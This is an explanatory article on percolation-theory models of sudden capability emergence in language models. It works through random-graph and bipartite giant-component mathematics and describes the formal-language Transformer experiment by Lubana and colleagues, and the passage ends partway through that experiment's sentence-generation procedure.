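# Percolation models of capability emergence in neural networks

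## Background on sudden abilities, phase transitions and percolation

Percolation models of capability emergence are mathematical accounts of why a neural network sometimes acquires an ability abruptly, after long training with almost no sign of it. They use percolation theory, the branch of probability that studies how scattered points join into a connected whole as links form between them at random. When links are sparse, the points form only small clusters, but past a certain density, one cluster contains a fixed share of all the points. The models treat facts in the training data as links and the sudden ability as a result of this large cluster forming. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea most directly in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They trained small language models on an artificial language and compared the moment of sudden learning with a percolation threshold.

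### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes such a model as learning from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. If that probability was 50%, the loss at that position is 0.69, and if it was 99%, the loss is 0.01.

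Training repeats one small step, called an iteration. The training program draws a batch of text samples, computes the loss on them, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

In online learning, each batch is newly sampled, so the model is unlikely to train on the same sample twice, and the number of iterations also measures how much data it has been trained on. Sudden abilities that appear in this setting therefore differ from grokking, a superficially similar effect in which a network trains repeatedly on a small fixed dataset, fits it, and only much later generalises to new examples. Lubana and colleagues doubt that the known explanations of grokking apply to online learning, because those explanations involve a stage of perfect memorisation and online learning has no fixed dataset to memorise.

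### Abilities that appear suddenly

Loss falls with scale along a regular curve over more than seven orders of magnitude, so researchers can fit the curve to small models and roughly predict the loss of a much larger one. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases where performance on particular tasks could not be predicted this way. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which implies that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance on such a task stays near random guessing until models reach some critical scale, then climbs well above it, a change they described as a phase transition.

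The standard example of a sudden ability is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family of models, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters gets under 1% of such sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model gets 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model gets 80%. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the largest model gets only 25–26% of four-digit sums and 9–10% of five-digit sums right.

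The critical scale also varies between models on the same task. On a benchmark that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, Wei and colleagues place the rise in performance at about 2·10^22 training operations for GPT-3 and about 10^23, five times as many, for Google's LaMDA. They add that better training data might make an ability appear at a smaller scale. A theory of emergence therefore has to explain what moves the threshold as well as predict a steep curve.

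Total loss can fall smoothly while the score on a task jumps, partly because total loss is an average over all tokens. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* compares this to weather, which is much harder to predict for a single day than as a seasonal average. Suppose that one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer of a three-digit sum, and that the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 2 to 0. The total loss then falls by 0.00002, which is too little to notice on a plot.

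Averaging can hide a jump inside a smooth total, but it doesn't explain why the jump happens. In 2022 Wei and colleagues found few compelling explanations beyond intuitions, such as that a task with many sequential steps needs a network with enough layers to carry them out. Some researchers have since argued that the jumps are largely an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, in which case there may be no real transition to explain.

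Researchers disagree about what "emergence" means. In *Emergence*, a survey of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) defines it by novelty, a property of the whole that the parts lack, and says that no one has established whether emergence requires discontinuity. Krakauer and colleagues complain that sudden gains on benchmarks have little to do with any technical sense of the term. Neural network researchers have still mostly used the word more narrowly, for the sudden appearance of an ability as data, model size or compute grows. Lubana and colleagues partly address the criticism by requiring that several tasks improve together, and that the improvement coincide with the model's learning some structure in the data on which all those tasks depend. Grammar would be such a structure, since every task that calls for a well-formed sentence depends on it.

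### Phases and transitions

The analogy with physics is useful only if its terms have exact meanings, which a piece of iron can illustrate. Each iron atom acts as a tiny magnet. In a cool, idealised piece of iron, these magnets line up, making the whole piece magnetic. Heat disturbs the alignment, and above about 770 °C, the Curie temperature, the atomic magnets point in all directions and the overall magnetism disappears.

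Temperature is the control parameter here, the quantity that the experimenter varies. A phase is a range of the control parameter over which the system's properties change only gradually, and the critical point is the value at which the system changes from one phase to the other. Magnetization, the strength of the overall alignment, is the order parameter, which is zero in the hot phase and grows in the cold one.

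As iron cools slowly from above 770 °C, its magnetization stays at zero down to the critical point and then grows without a jump, though the curve has a sharp corner there. In the simplified model in *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (Solé and De Domenico, 2025), magnetization grows as the square root of the distance below the critical temperature. Physicists call this a second-order or continuous transition.

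The same iron can also show a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps. This happens below 770 °C when an external magnetic field that points up is weakened and then reversed. As the field passes through zero, the equilibrium magnetization jumps from a positive value (up) to a negative one (down).

Iron shows a crossover when it is heated in a steady external magnetic field. The field keeps some of the atoms aligned at every temperature. Magnetization still drops quickly around 770 °C, and on a coarse plot the curve could look like the earlier one, but it has no corner, and a larger block of iron would not produce one.

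Strictly, a phase transition has a sharp corner, or singularity, only in the limit of infinite system size, as Solé and De Domenico point out. In a grain of a few hundred atoms, thermal fluctuations smooth out even a genuine transition. A steep curve from a single system therefore cannot show whether the change is a transition or a crossover. Telling them apart requires comparing systems of different sizes, because only a true transition sharpens as the system grows. This makes it difficult in practice to call emergence in neural networks a phase transition, since the networks and their training data are always finite.

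### Random links and the giant component

Simon Broadbent and John Hammersley introduced percolation theory in 1957 to study how the random properties of a porous medium affect the passage of a fluid through it (Roberts, 2025, *Percolation on Growing Graphs with Infinite-order Phase Transitions*). In the usual version, the medium is a lattice, and each link between neighbouring points is open with some probability p. Below a critical value p_c, the percolation threshold, every cluster of points connected by open links is finite. Above it, an infinite cluster exists, and fluid can travel any distance.

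A simpler version has no lattice. In *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, Erdős and Rényi (1960) started with n isolated nodes and added links one at a time, choosing each at random from all the pairs not yet joined. The control parameter is the mean degree c, the average number of links per node. Every link has two ends, so c is twice the number of links divided by n. They proved that for large n the biggest cluster has order log n nodes when c is below 1, order n^(2/3) when c equals 1, and a number proportional to n when c is above 1. In this last case the biggest cluster is called the giant component, and it holds a fixed share of all nodes however large the graph is.

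*Introduction to graphs* explains in a few lines why the threshold is 1. An exploration outwards from any node first reaches c neighbours on average. Each neighbour has, on average, another c links besides the one that led to it, so there are about c² nodes at distance two and c^k at distance k. If c is below 1, these numbers shrink with distance and the exploration soon dies out. If c is above 1, they grow, and the exploration has a fair chance of continuing until it begins to run short of new nodes.

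A similar argument gives the size of the giant component. Let y be the share of nodes inside it. A node lies outside only if none of its links leads in. In a large random graph the number of links from a node into the giant component follows a Poisson distribution (the usual law for counts of rare independent events) with mean cy, so the chance of having no such link is e^(−cy). That chance must equal the share of nodes outside:

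1 − y = e^(−cy)

When c is 1 or less, the only solution is y = 0. When c is greater than 1, there is also a positive solution, and this solution describes the graph.

For a million nodes, the formulas give the following contrast between a mean degree of 0.5 and one of 1.5.

| | Mean degree 0.5 | Mean degree 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| Nodes with no link at all | 61% | 22% |
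| Expected nodes at distance ten | 0.001 | 58 (slightly fewer in practice) |
| Largest cluster | about 40 nodes | about 583,000 nodes |
| Chance that a path joins two random nodes | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 3 |

Tripling the number of links makes two random nodes several hundred thousand times more likely to be in the same cluster. Much of the change happens over a narrower range of link counts. Spencer reports in *The Giant Component* a computer simulation with a million nodes, in which the largest cluster had 168 nodes at 400,000 links (mean degree 0.8) and 309,433 nodes at 600,000 links (mean degree 1.2).

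There is only ever one giant cluster. If two clusters each held a fixed share of the nodes, there would be so many possible links between them that one of the next few random links would almost certainly merge them. Spencer compares the largest cluster to Jupiter and the next largest to the dwarf planet Ceres, with nothing the size of Saturn in between.

This growth is fast but continuous. Just above the threshold, y is close to 2(c − 1), so the giant component holds about 2% of the nodes at a mean degree of 1.01. In the terms used for iron, the share of nodes in the largest cluster is an order parameter, and the transition is second-order because this share rises continuously from zero at c = 1, where its slope changes abruptly.

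Other structures in the same random graph behave differently. *Introduction to graphs* describes the 3-core, the largest part of the graph in which every node has at least three links to others in that part. It is practically absent until the mean degree reaches about 3.35, when it suddenly appears with 27% of all nodes. So if an ability depends on connections in the data, the kind of connection determines both where the change happens and whether it is a jump. A single path between two facts is a much weaker requirement than several links at every node.

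The corner in the curve is rounded in finite graphs, as it is in small grains of iron. Spencer describes a critical window around c = 1 in which the sizes of the largest clusters depend on chance. For a graph of n nodes, the window's width in mean degree is of order n^(−1/3), or about 0.1 for a thousand nodes and 0.01 for a million. Graphs the size of a small artificial vocabulary should therefore show a visibly rounded rise, even though the underlying transition is sharp.

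### Facts as links

Lubana and colleagues apply this to learning by representing what a model could know as a bipartite graph, which has two kinds of node and links only between nodes of different kinds. One kind is entities, which are nouns such as *man*. The other is properties, which are descriptors and verbs that may apply to an entity, such as *tall* or *walk*. A training sentence in which a man walks supplies the link between *man* and *walk*.

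Suppose the training data have linked *man* to both *walk* and *tall*, but *woman* only to *tall*. A path still runs from *woman* through *tall* and *man* to *walk*, so a model that has learned the shared property has some basis for accepting *woman* with *walk*. Without a path, it has no such basis. While links are sparse, the model can therefore handle few pairs it has not seen. Once a giant component forms, a short stretch of training connects a large share of all possible pairs, giving the model a basis for inferring even pairs that never appeared in the data.

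Online learning fits this picture well, because each fresh batch can add new links, and the number of iterations acts as the control parameter. The smooth loss also fits, because each new link improves prediction on the few sentences it concerns and so lowers the total loss slightly, while performance on unseen pairs improves only once the clusters join. This account assumes that a network uses indirect paths about as soon as they exist, which only experiments can check. The assumption yields a testable prediction that the ability should appear when the links seen in training reach the percolation threshold, which depends on the number of entities and the number of properties in the graph.

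## The mathematics of percolation on a graph of entities and properties

Lubana and colleagues write the facts in the training data as a table and ask which blanks a chain of facts could fill. They use percolation theory to calculate the number of facts at which such chains begin to span a large share of the table.

### Facts as a matrix

The table is the concept density matrix, D. It has a row for each of the |E| entities and a column for each of the |K| properties, and each entry is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much training data combines the two. For the comparison with percolation, Lubana and colleagues reduce this to a 1 if the model has met the pair in a sentence and a 0 if it has not. Their example has three rows and three columns:

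| D | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Five of the nine entries are 0. One of these is for a stoic lawyer, a combination that makes sense but does not appear in the data. The other four (a ringing man, a ringing lawyer, a walking telephone and a stoic telephone) make no sense. A model that had only memorised the table could not distinguish the missing combination from the four senseless ones.

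Comparing the rows brings out the difference. Multiplying D by its transpose Dᵀ, which is the same table with rows and columns swapped, gives a table C = DDᵀ that counts how many properties any two entities share:

| C | Man | Lawyer | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Man and Lawyer share one property, Walk, and Telephone shares nothing with either. Multiplying C by D then passes properties between entities that have something in common. To get the new entry for Lawyer and Stoic, take each entity in turn, multiply the number of properties it shares with Lawyer by its own entry for Stoic, and add up the results for Man, Lawyer and Telephone:

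(1 × 1) + (1 × 0) + (0 × 0) = 1

The same sum for Lawyer and Ring is (1 × 0) + (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 0. The whole product looks like this:

| CD | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Lawyer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The stoic lawyer is now within reach although no sentence described one, and the four nonsensical combinations are still at zero.

Lubana and colleagues call this product the first-order concept propagation matrix. The general version repeats the multiplication n times:

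T(n) = (DDᵀ)ⁿ D

Here n is the number of inference steps, and T(0) is D. When D contains only 0s and 1s, each entry of T(n) counts the routes of exactly 2n + 1 links between an entity and a property, including routes that double back. The entry for Lawyer and Stoic in T(1) is 1, which counts the route Lawyer–Walk–Man–Stoic. If the shortest path between an entity and a property has 2k + 1 links, their entry first becomes non-zero in T(k). It stays non-zero afterwards because a longer route can always go back and forth over the same link. The entry for Lawyer and Stoic grows to 3 in T(2). The entry for Lawyer and Ring is 0 for every n because no route connects their clusters.

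The cluster of Man, Lawyer, Walk and Stoic is a small part of the human concept class. Lubana and colleagues use "concept class" for a group of entities that share one pool of valid properties. Their training data never combine an entity with a property from another class, so D splits into separate blocks, and percolation has to happen inside each block.

The ability depends on how many entries of T(n) are non-zero when n is unlimited. If the giant component contains a fraction S_E of a class's entities and a fraction S_K of its properties, it provides a path for a fraction S_E × S_K of the class's entity-property pairs. In a large graph, the small clusters add almost nothing to this fraction.

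### Where the threshold lies

In the simple random graph, the giant component appears when each node reached in an exploration leads to one new node on average. The same criterion works for entities and properties, but the exploration alternates between two kinds of node, and a node reached along a link tends to have more links than a node picked at random. Suppose that half of the nodes in a graph have one link and half have three. Three quarters of all link ends belong to the three-link nodes, so a random link leads to a three-link node three quarters of the time.

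Newman, Strogatz and Watts (2001), in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, handle both complications with generating functions, and Lubana and colleagues take over their method. A generating function packs a whole probability distribution into one expression. If p_k is the probability that a node has k links, then

G(x) = p_0 + p_1·x + p_2·x² + p_3·x³ + …

The variable x only keeps the probabilities separate, as coefficients of different powers. The slope of G at x = 1 is the mean number of links, ⟨k⟩, where angle brackets denote an average over nodes, and the second derivative there is ⟨k(k−1)⟩. If m independent counts each have the generating function G(x), their total has the generating function G(x)ᵐ, because multiplying powers of x adds their exponents. For example, the coefficient of x³ in G(x)² is the probability that two independently chosen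 nodes have three links in total.

Next comes the node at the end of a link. A node with k links is k times as likely to be there as a node with one link, so the probability of arriving at it is k·p_k/⟨k⟩. One of its links is the one just followed, which leaves k − 1 to explore. The generating function for this number of onward links is

g(x) = G′(x)/⟨k⟩

and its mean, the slope at x = 1, is ⟨k(k−1)⟩/⟨k⟩. In the graph with one-link and three-link nodes, a random node has two links on average, and a node reached along a link has 1.5 onward links.

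Now follow a random link to the entity at its end and count the entities in the cluster found there. Let H(x) be the generating function for this count. The entity itself contributes one, which is a factor of x. Each of its onward links leads to a property, and each onward link of that property leads to another entity, which has a cluster of its own with the same distribution H. Writing g₁ for the onward links of entities and g₂ for those of properties, this gives

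H(x) = x · g₁(g₂(H(x)))

The function appears in its own definition, just as a branch of a tree consists of smaller branches. The equation holds only if the branches of a cluster never rejoin to form loops. Newman and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the chance of a loop in a finite cluster is inversely proportional to the number of nodes in the graph. Below the threshold, where all clusters are small, the error therefore approaches zero as the graph grows.

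The average size of the cluster is the slope of H at x = 1. Differentiating both sides there gives H′(1) = 1 + R·H′(1), and so

H′(1) = 1/(1 − R)

R is the mean number of onward links of an entity multiplied by the mean number of onward links of a property. It is the average number of new entities that one entity leads to through its properties. As R approaches 1, the average cluster size grows without limit, and the giant component forms at R = 1.

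It remains to bring in the training data. Start from the graph of all valid pairs and suppose that the model has met each of them with probability p. Every onward link then exists with probability p, so both factors of R shrink to p times their original value, and R becomes p²R. The threshold is the p at which this equals 1. With subscript 1 for entities and 2 for properties in the graph of valid pairs, it is

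p_c = √[ ⟨k⟩₁⟨k⟩₂ / (⟨k(k−1)⟩₁⟨k(k−1)⟩₂) ]

Hooyberghs, Van Schaeybroeck and Indekeu (2010) point out in *Percolation on bipartite scale-free networks* that p_c is the geometric mean of two thresholds, one for a network containing only nodes like the entities and the other for a network containing only nodes like the properties.

In a concept class every property is valid for every entity. Each entity then has |K| possible links and each property has |E|, so the formula reduces to

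p_c = 1/√((|E|−1)(|K|−1)) ≈ 1/√(|E||K|)

Since there are |E||K| possible pairs, the number of links at the threshold is about √(|E||K|).

With n entities and n properties, the threshold is n links among 2n nodes, which is a mean degree of 1, as in the simple random graph. When the two sides differ in size, the geometric mean √(|E||K|) is smaller than the ordinary average, so the giant component appears at a mean degree below 1. At the threshold, an entity has √(|K|/|E|) links on average and a property has √(|E|/|K|). The product of these numbers is 1, and *Random Oxford Graphs* states that a giant component exists when the product of the two mean degrees is above 1.

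*Giant Component in Random Multipartite Graphs with Given Degree Sequences* (2013) rigorously proves the threshold for graphs with any number of node types. It also shows that the two-type case reduces to the condition Newman and colleagues had derived without a rigorous proof. *Asymptotic normality of the giant component size in a random bipartite graph* (Shabanov and Zakharov, 2026) proves how much the size of the giant component varies by chance when the two sides are equal in size. With 1,000 nodes on each side and a mean degree of 1.5, its formula gives a giant component of about 1,166 nodes, with a standard deviation of 59. The threshold is therefore proved for random graphs, but it is uncertain whether a neural network's learning resembles such a graph.

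If the ability appears at the percolation threshold, the number of training iterations needed to reach it should be proportional to √(|E||K|), since training adds links at a steady rate while few pairs have come up twice. With the number of entities fixed, quadrupling the number of properties should therefore double the iterations needed. Because the number of possible entity-property pairs grows faster than the data needed, the model can generalise from a smaller share of the facts in larger classes.

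### The size of the giant component

The language in the experiment has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. That makes 162,000 possible pairs per class, and the threshold is √162,000, or about 402 links, which is 0.25% of the pairs. Together the ten classes need about 4,025 links, which equals √(900 × 18,000), so the number of classes does not affect the total.

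Lubana and colleagues also restrict training to a random 15% of the valid pairs, which leaves 24,300 eligible pairs in each class. This cuts the number of possible onward links at every node to 15% of its original value and raises p_c to about 1.7% of the eligible pairs. The threshold therefore stays at about 400 links, although the restriction limits how much a model can eventually memorise. Repeated pairs also have little effect this early in training, since a random sample of about 405 eligible pairs contains 402 different ones.

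Below the threshold, clusters stay small. Let a be the mean number of links per entity and b the mean number per property. If links are placed at random, the cluster around a random entity contains an average of 1/(1 − ab) entities, according to a formula from Newman and colleagues. This average is 1.3 with half the number of links needed to reach the threshold, and 5.3 with nine tenths of that number.

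Above the threshold, the argument that gave the size of the giant component in the simple random graph now gives two linked equations, because entities link only to properties and properties only to entities:

1 − S_E = e^(−a·S_K)

1 − S_K = e^(−b·S_E)

At the threshold of this class, a is √20, or 4.47, and b is 0.224. Both grow in proportion to the number of links, so at 1.5 times the threshold they are 6.71 and 0.335. The equations have no closed-form solution, but repeated substitution converges quickly. With these values of a and b, a first guess of S_E = 0.8 gives S_K = 0.235 from the second equation, and the first equation then gives S_E = 0.794. After a few more rounds, S_E settles at 0.790 and S_K at 0.233. At twice the threshold, S_E is 0.955 and S_K is 0.348.

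| Links | Multiple of threshold | Entities in giant component | Properties in giant component | Pairs joined by a path | Pairs seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 443 | 1.1 | 28% | 7% | 2% | 0.27% |
| 604 | 1.5 | 79% | 23% | 18% | 0.37% |
| 805 | 2 | 96% | 35% | 33% | 0.50% |
| 2,012 | 5 | nearly 100% | 67% | 67% | 1.2% |

These figures strictly apply only to very large graphs with the same proportions, and results for a class with only 90 entities would vary around them. They still show how much the paths could contribute. At twice the threshold, a model's data contains one pair in 200, and the paths in that data would support an inference about one pair in three.

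Entities join the giant component much faster than properties do. At twice the threshold number of links, entities have an average of about nine links each, enough to bring in nearly all of them. Properties have an average of less than half a link each, and 64% have none. Almost every property that has appeared even once is already in the giant component. From here on, the model is limited more by properties that have never appeared than by missing connections, because no chain of facts leads to a property that has never appeared with any entity. Bringing 95% of the properties into the giant component takes about 5,400 links, 13 times the threshold. The theory therefore predicts a fast rise followed by a long, slow climb for a class with many more properties than entities.

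### How the growth begins

Near the threshold the size of the giant component follows a power law, S ∝ (p − p_c)^β, and the exponent β describes how abruptly it sets in. The two equations give its value. When S_E and S_K are small, e^(−z) is close to 1 − z + z²/2. Using this in both equations and substituting one into the other leaves, near the threshold,

S_E ≈ ab·S_E − ½(1 + b)·S_E²

One solution is S_E = 0. Dividing by S_E gives the other:

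S_E ≈ 2(ab − 1)/(1 + b)

Since ab equals (p/p_c)², ab − 1 is close to 2(p − p_c)/p_c. The shares of entities and properties in the giant component therefore both grow in proportion to p − p_c, so β = 1, as Lubana and colleagues also find. In the class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the giant component contains 3.3% of the entities and 0.7% of the properties when there are 1% more links than at the threshold.

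The share of pairs joined by a path grows more slowly at first than the share of nodes. It is the product of two shares that each grow in proportion to p − p_c, so it grows in proportion to (p − p_c)². At 1% above the threshold it is only about 0.02%. The curve for pairs therefore has zero slope at p_c, where the curve for nodes has a corner. A test on unseen combinations comes closer to measuring pairs than nodes, so even a perfect percolation process could look smooth in a plot of test scores.

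The value β = 1 also depends on how evenly the links are spread. In a general graph, the coefficient of the squared term contains the average ⟨k(k−1)(k−2)⟩, and a few extremely well-connected nodes, or hubs, can make that average infinite. *Percolation Critical Exponents in Scale-Free Networks* (Cohen, ben-Avraham and Havlin, 2002) works out the consequences for networks with one kind of node, where the share of nodes with k links falls as k^(−λ). A smaller λ means more hubs.

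If λ is above 4, the average is finite and β is 1. If λ is between 3 and 4, the average diverges, and a larger term proportional to S^(λ−2) replaces the squared one. Dividing by S as before leaves S^(λ−3) proportional to p − p_c, and so

β = 1/(λ − 3)

For λ = 3.5 this gives β = 2. Halving the distance to the threshold then cuts the giant component to a quarter of its size instead of a half, and even the curve for nodes has no corner at the threshold. Cohen and colleagues therefore classify these transitions as higher than second order. They removed nodes at random, whereas training adds links, but *Self-similar Dynamics in Percolation and Sandpile* (2026) gives the same β for links.

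If λ is below 3, ⟨k²⟩ also diverges and the threshold falls to zero. In an infinite network, any fixed share of the links, however small, then contains a giant component. According to Hooyberghs and colleagues, a bipartite graph needs hubs on only one side for this to happen. In a finite graph, the threshold stays above zero but falls as the graph grows.

Lubana and colleagues' language has no such hubs, because they choose the valid links uniformly at random. Ordinary language may well have them, since a descriptor like *large* applies to very many nouns. If so, √(|E||K|) would overestimate the data needed to connect the facts of a real language, and the onset might be too gradual to call sudden.

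### Links that are not independent or not reliable

The derivation of √(|E||K|) assumes that training adds links independently and with equal probability. Training text could easily violate this, for instance if nouns that already appear with many descriptors tend to acquire new ones faster. *On random bipartite graphs evolving by degrees* (2025) gives the threshold for a process in which well-connected nodes attract further links. The threshold is √(|E||K|) links divided by a constant that depends on the strength of the attraction on each side. When both strengths equal 1, the constant is 2, so the giant component appears after half as many links. Because the threshold still scales as the square root, an experiment that varies only the number of properties would find the same exponent with or without this kind of preference. Only the absolute number of links would differ.

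Hooyberghs and colleagues studied the opposite preference, where networks tend to lose the links between hubs. If the share of nodes with k links falls as k^(−2.5) on both sides, random removal of links never destroys the giant component. But if the chance of keeping a link is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of its two nodes' degrees, the network behaves like one with an exponent of 4, and the giant component disappears when the fraction of links kept falls below a finite threshold.

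Real bipartite graphs also contain more overlap than random ones. Newman and colleagues compared their theory with records of physicists and their papers. Given how many papers each physicist wrote and how many authors each paper had, the theory predicted an average of 16.7 co-authors per physicist, but the actual average was 9.3. Newman and colleagues suggest that people keep working with the same colleagues, so many links lead back to someone already reached. Facts about related entities plausibly overlap in the same way, and a set of facts with a lot of overlap would probably need more links to percolate than the formula gives.

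A more serious difficulty is that percolation treats every link as equally reliable. Suppose that one sentence in the training data, perhaps from a children's story, describes a walking telephone. This adds a link between Telephone and Walk, which makes a ringing lawyer reachable by the route Lawyer–Walk–Telephone–Ring. The two concept classes have now merged, and the theory no longer distinguishes the stoic lawyer from the nonsensical ringing one.

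The original definition of D could solve this problem because its entries need not be 0 or 1. If the odd sentence counts for only 0.01, the first-order entry for Lawyer and Ring is 0.01, against 1 for Lawyer and Stoic, and a model could still tell them apart. But the percolation argument depends only on whether an entry is zero, so this information is lost. Lubana and colleagues avoid the problem by setting rare combinations to zero and training on a language whose sentences always follow its rules.

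The square-root scaling may hold even without this assumption. In community detection, a related problem in statistics, a method has to recover hidden groups from links that are more common within groups than between them. Lubana and colleagues note that the link density at which recovery becomes possible scales the same way as p_c. A model that weighed noisy evidence statistically might therefore show the same exponent as one that followed chains of certain facts. This makes the prediction more robust, but it also means that finding the predicted exponent would not prove that the model's knowledge percolates.

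### Inference with a limited number of steps

Everything so far has assumed that a model can use a chain of any length. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the match with percolation is exact only in that case, and they estimate what a model could reach in n steps. An entity has ⟨k⟩₁ links on average and a property has ⟨k⟩₂, now counting only the links seen in training. A walk outwards along 2n + 1 links therefore leads from one entity to about ⟨k⟩₁ⁿ⁺¹⟨k⟩₂ⁿ properties. Multiplying by the number of entities gives the number of pairs within reach:

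|E| · ⟨k⟩₁ⁿ⁺¹ · ⟨k⟩₂ⁿ

The paper calls this a fraction, but it is a count, and dividing it by |E||K| gives the fraction.

They take the calculation no further, but their formula also gives the number of links needed, worked out here. If training has supplied L links, then ⟨k⟩₁ is L/|E| and ⟨k⟩₂ is L/|K|. The share f of pairs within reach becomes

f = L²ⁿ⁺¹ / (|E||K|)ⁿ⁺¹

Fixing f at some level, such as 10%, and solving for L gives

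L = f^(1/(2n+1)) · (|E||K|)^((n+1)/(2n+1))

The number of links needed therefore grows as a power of |E||K| that depends on the number of steps. The table applies this estimate to the class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Its last row uses the two giant-component equations instead, because the estimate ignores overlap between routes, which becomes significant when chains are long.

| Steps | Longest chain | Exponent | Effect of doubling the properties | Links needed to reach 10% of pairs |
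|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 link | 1 | × 2.00 | 16,200 |
| 1 | 3 links | 2/3 | × 1.59 | 1,380 |
| 2 | 5 links | 3/5 | × 1.52 | 840 |
| 3 | 7 links | 4/7 | × 1.49 | 680 |
| Unlimited | any length | 1/2 | × 1.41 | 520 |

With no inference steps, the model only memorises, so it must be trained on 10% of the pairs to reproduce 10% of them. A single step reduces that requirement by more than nine tenths, and further steps reduce it much less. The exponents are also close together once there is at least one step. An experiment can easily distinguish memorisation, which has an exponent of 1, from inference of some kind, but distinguishing two steps from an unlimited number means telling an exponent of 0.6 from one of 0.5, which requires precise measurements or a wide range of class sizes.

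A true percolation transition occurs only when the number of steps is unlimited. For any fixed number of steps n, the share of pairs within reach grows as a smooth power of the number of links L, with no threshold. The growth can still be steep, since doubling L multiplies the share by 8 for one step and by 32 for two. As the graph grows, reaching a given share also takes more links relative to the percolation threshold. A one-step model reaches 10% of the pairs in this class at 3.4 times the threshold number of links, and at 34 times the threshold in a class with a million times as many pairs. In a very large graph, the giant component could therefore form without noticeably affecting such a model.

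A limit on path length that rises with the size of the graph gives an intermediate case. In *Limited path percolation in complex networks*, López, Parshani and colleagues (2007) removed some of a network's links and counted two nodes as still connected only if the path between them was at most a fixed multiple of its original length. Such a limit matters because paths near the ordinary threshold are very long. In a simple random graph of N nodes, typical distances are of order log N when the graph is intact and of order N^(1/3) near the threshold. For a million nodes, N^(1/3) is 100, while the typical distance in an intact graph with a mean degree of 3 is about 13.

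López and colleagues found that a sharp transition still exists under this limit but requires more links. In the graph with a mean degree of 3, ordinary percolation requires a third of the links to be present. If paths may be at most 1.5 times their original length, percolation requires 69%. The ordinary threshold returns only when paths can be any length. A neural network restricted to fairly short chains of facts would therefore need noticeably more than √(|E||K|) links to acquire its ability, even if the rest of the theory were correct.

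## The experiment with Transformers trained on a formal language

To test whether a network uses indirect paths between facts, researchers need a list of every fact in the training data and every valid fact missing from it. Nobody has such a list for ordinary text, so Lubana and colleagues invented a language, trained small models on it and recorded when each ability appeared.

*The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024), presented at a workshop, reported that learning went through distinct phases and proposed percolation as a qualitative explanation. The full paper, a preprint from August 2024 that appeared at ICLR in 2025, includes the formula for the threshold. Because the percolation theory came after the first results, the phases are only weak evidence for it.

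### A definition of emergence in three parts

Lubana and colleagues call a capability emergent, as data, computation or the number of parameters grows, if it meets three conditions:

1. Performance improves discontinuously on a task that requires the capability.
2. Several tasks show such an improvement at the same time.
3. The model learns regularities in the process that generates the data, and the jump in the capability directly correlates with learning them.

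They define "regularity" only informally, as something that makes tasks easier once the model has learned it. Their example from large models is in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in a prompt to predict what comes next. Many tasks benefit from it, so performance on them improves together when a model acquires it. Researchers who have identified such a regularity can build a test for it and use the test to estimate when performance will start to improve in another training run. The score on that test then serves as an order parameter.

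The word "discontinuously" in the final definition is too strong for the paper's own theory, in which the giant component grows from zero without a jump. Read literally, the definition would exclude the ability that percolation is supposed to explain, so it makes more sense if it also covers a sharp change of slope. The preprint used "nonlinear" instead, which is too weak because almost every learning curve is nonlinear.

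Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the term "emergence" for cases where good performance comes with a new, simplified representation inside the network, whether or not the change is abrupt. Test scores alone cannot establish that. In this experiment, the only direct evidence from inside the network is a set of attention maps, which show where the model draws information from.

### Building a sentence

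The language has a grammar, which determines the order of the parts of speech, and type constraints, which determine which words may appear together. The grammar is probabilistic, so a program can generate endless sentences by choosing among its rules at random. These are the main rules:

| Part | Possible contents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Subject phrase, verb phrase | 1.0 |
| Subject phrase | One subject | 0.8 |
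| | Two subject phrases joined by a conjunction | 0.2 |
| Verb phrase | Linking verb, descriptor | 0.4 |
| | Verb, preposition, object phrase | 0.4 |
| | Two verb phrases joined by a conjunction | 0.2 |
| Object phrase | One object | 0.7 |
| | One object, a conjunction and another object phrase | 0.3 |
| Subject, object or descriptor | With an adjective | 0.8 |
| | Without an adjective | 0.2 |

Some phrases can contain phrases of the same kind, so sentences can become long. The average sentence has about 10 tokens, and Lubana and colleagues limited the length to 75.

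To build a short descriptive sentence, the program starts with a subject phrase and a verb phrase. It reduces the subject phrase to one subject (probability 0.8) and gives it an adjective (0.8). It then turns the verb phrase into a linking verb and a descriptor (0.4), and gives the descriptor an adjective of its own (0.8). The result is a template with no actual words in it:

adjective, subject, linking verb, adjective, descriptor

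Multiplying the probabilities shows that about 20% of all sentences have this template.

Next, the program fills in the words. It picks a subject, such as *subj5*, and then randomly picks one of the descriptors linked to that subject, such as *descriptor1496*. The adjectives and the linking verb come from short lists and do not depend on the subject. The finished sentence is *eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496*, which is like "young lawyer is very stoic" in English. Each word is a single token with an arbitrary number, so its spelling contains no information about its meaning.

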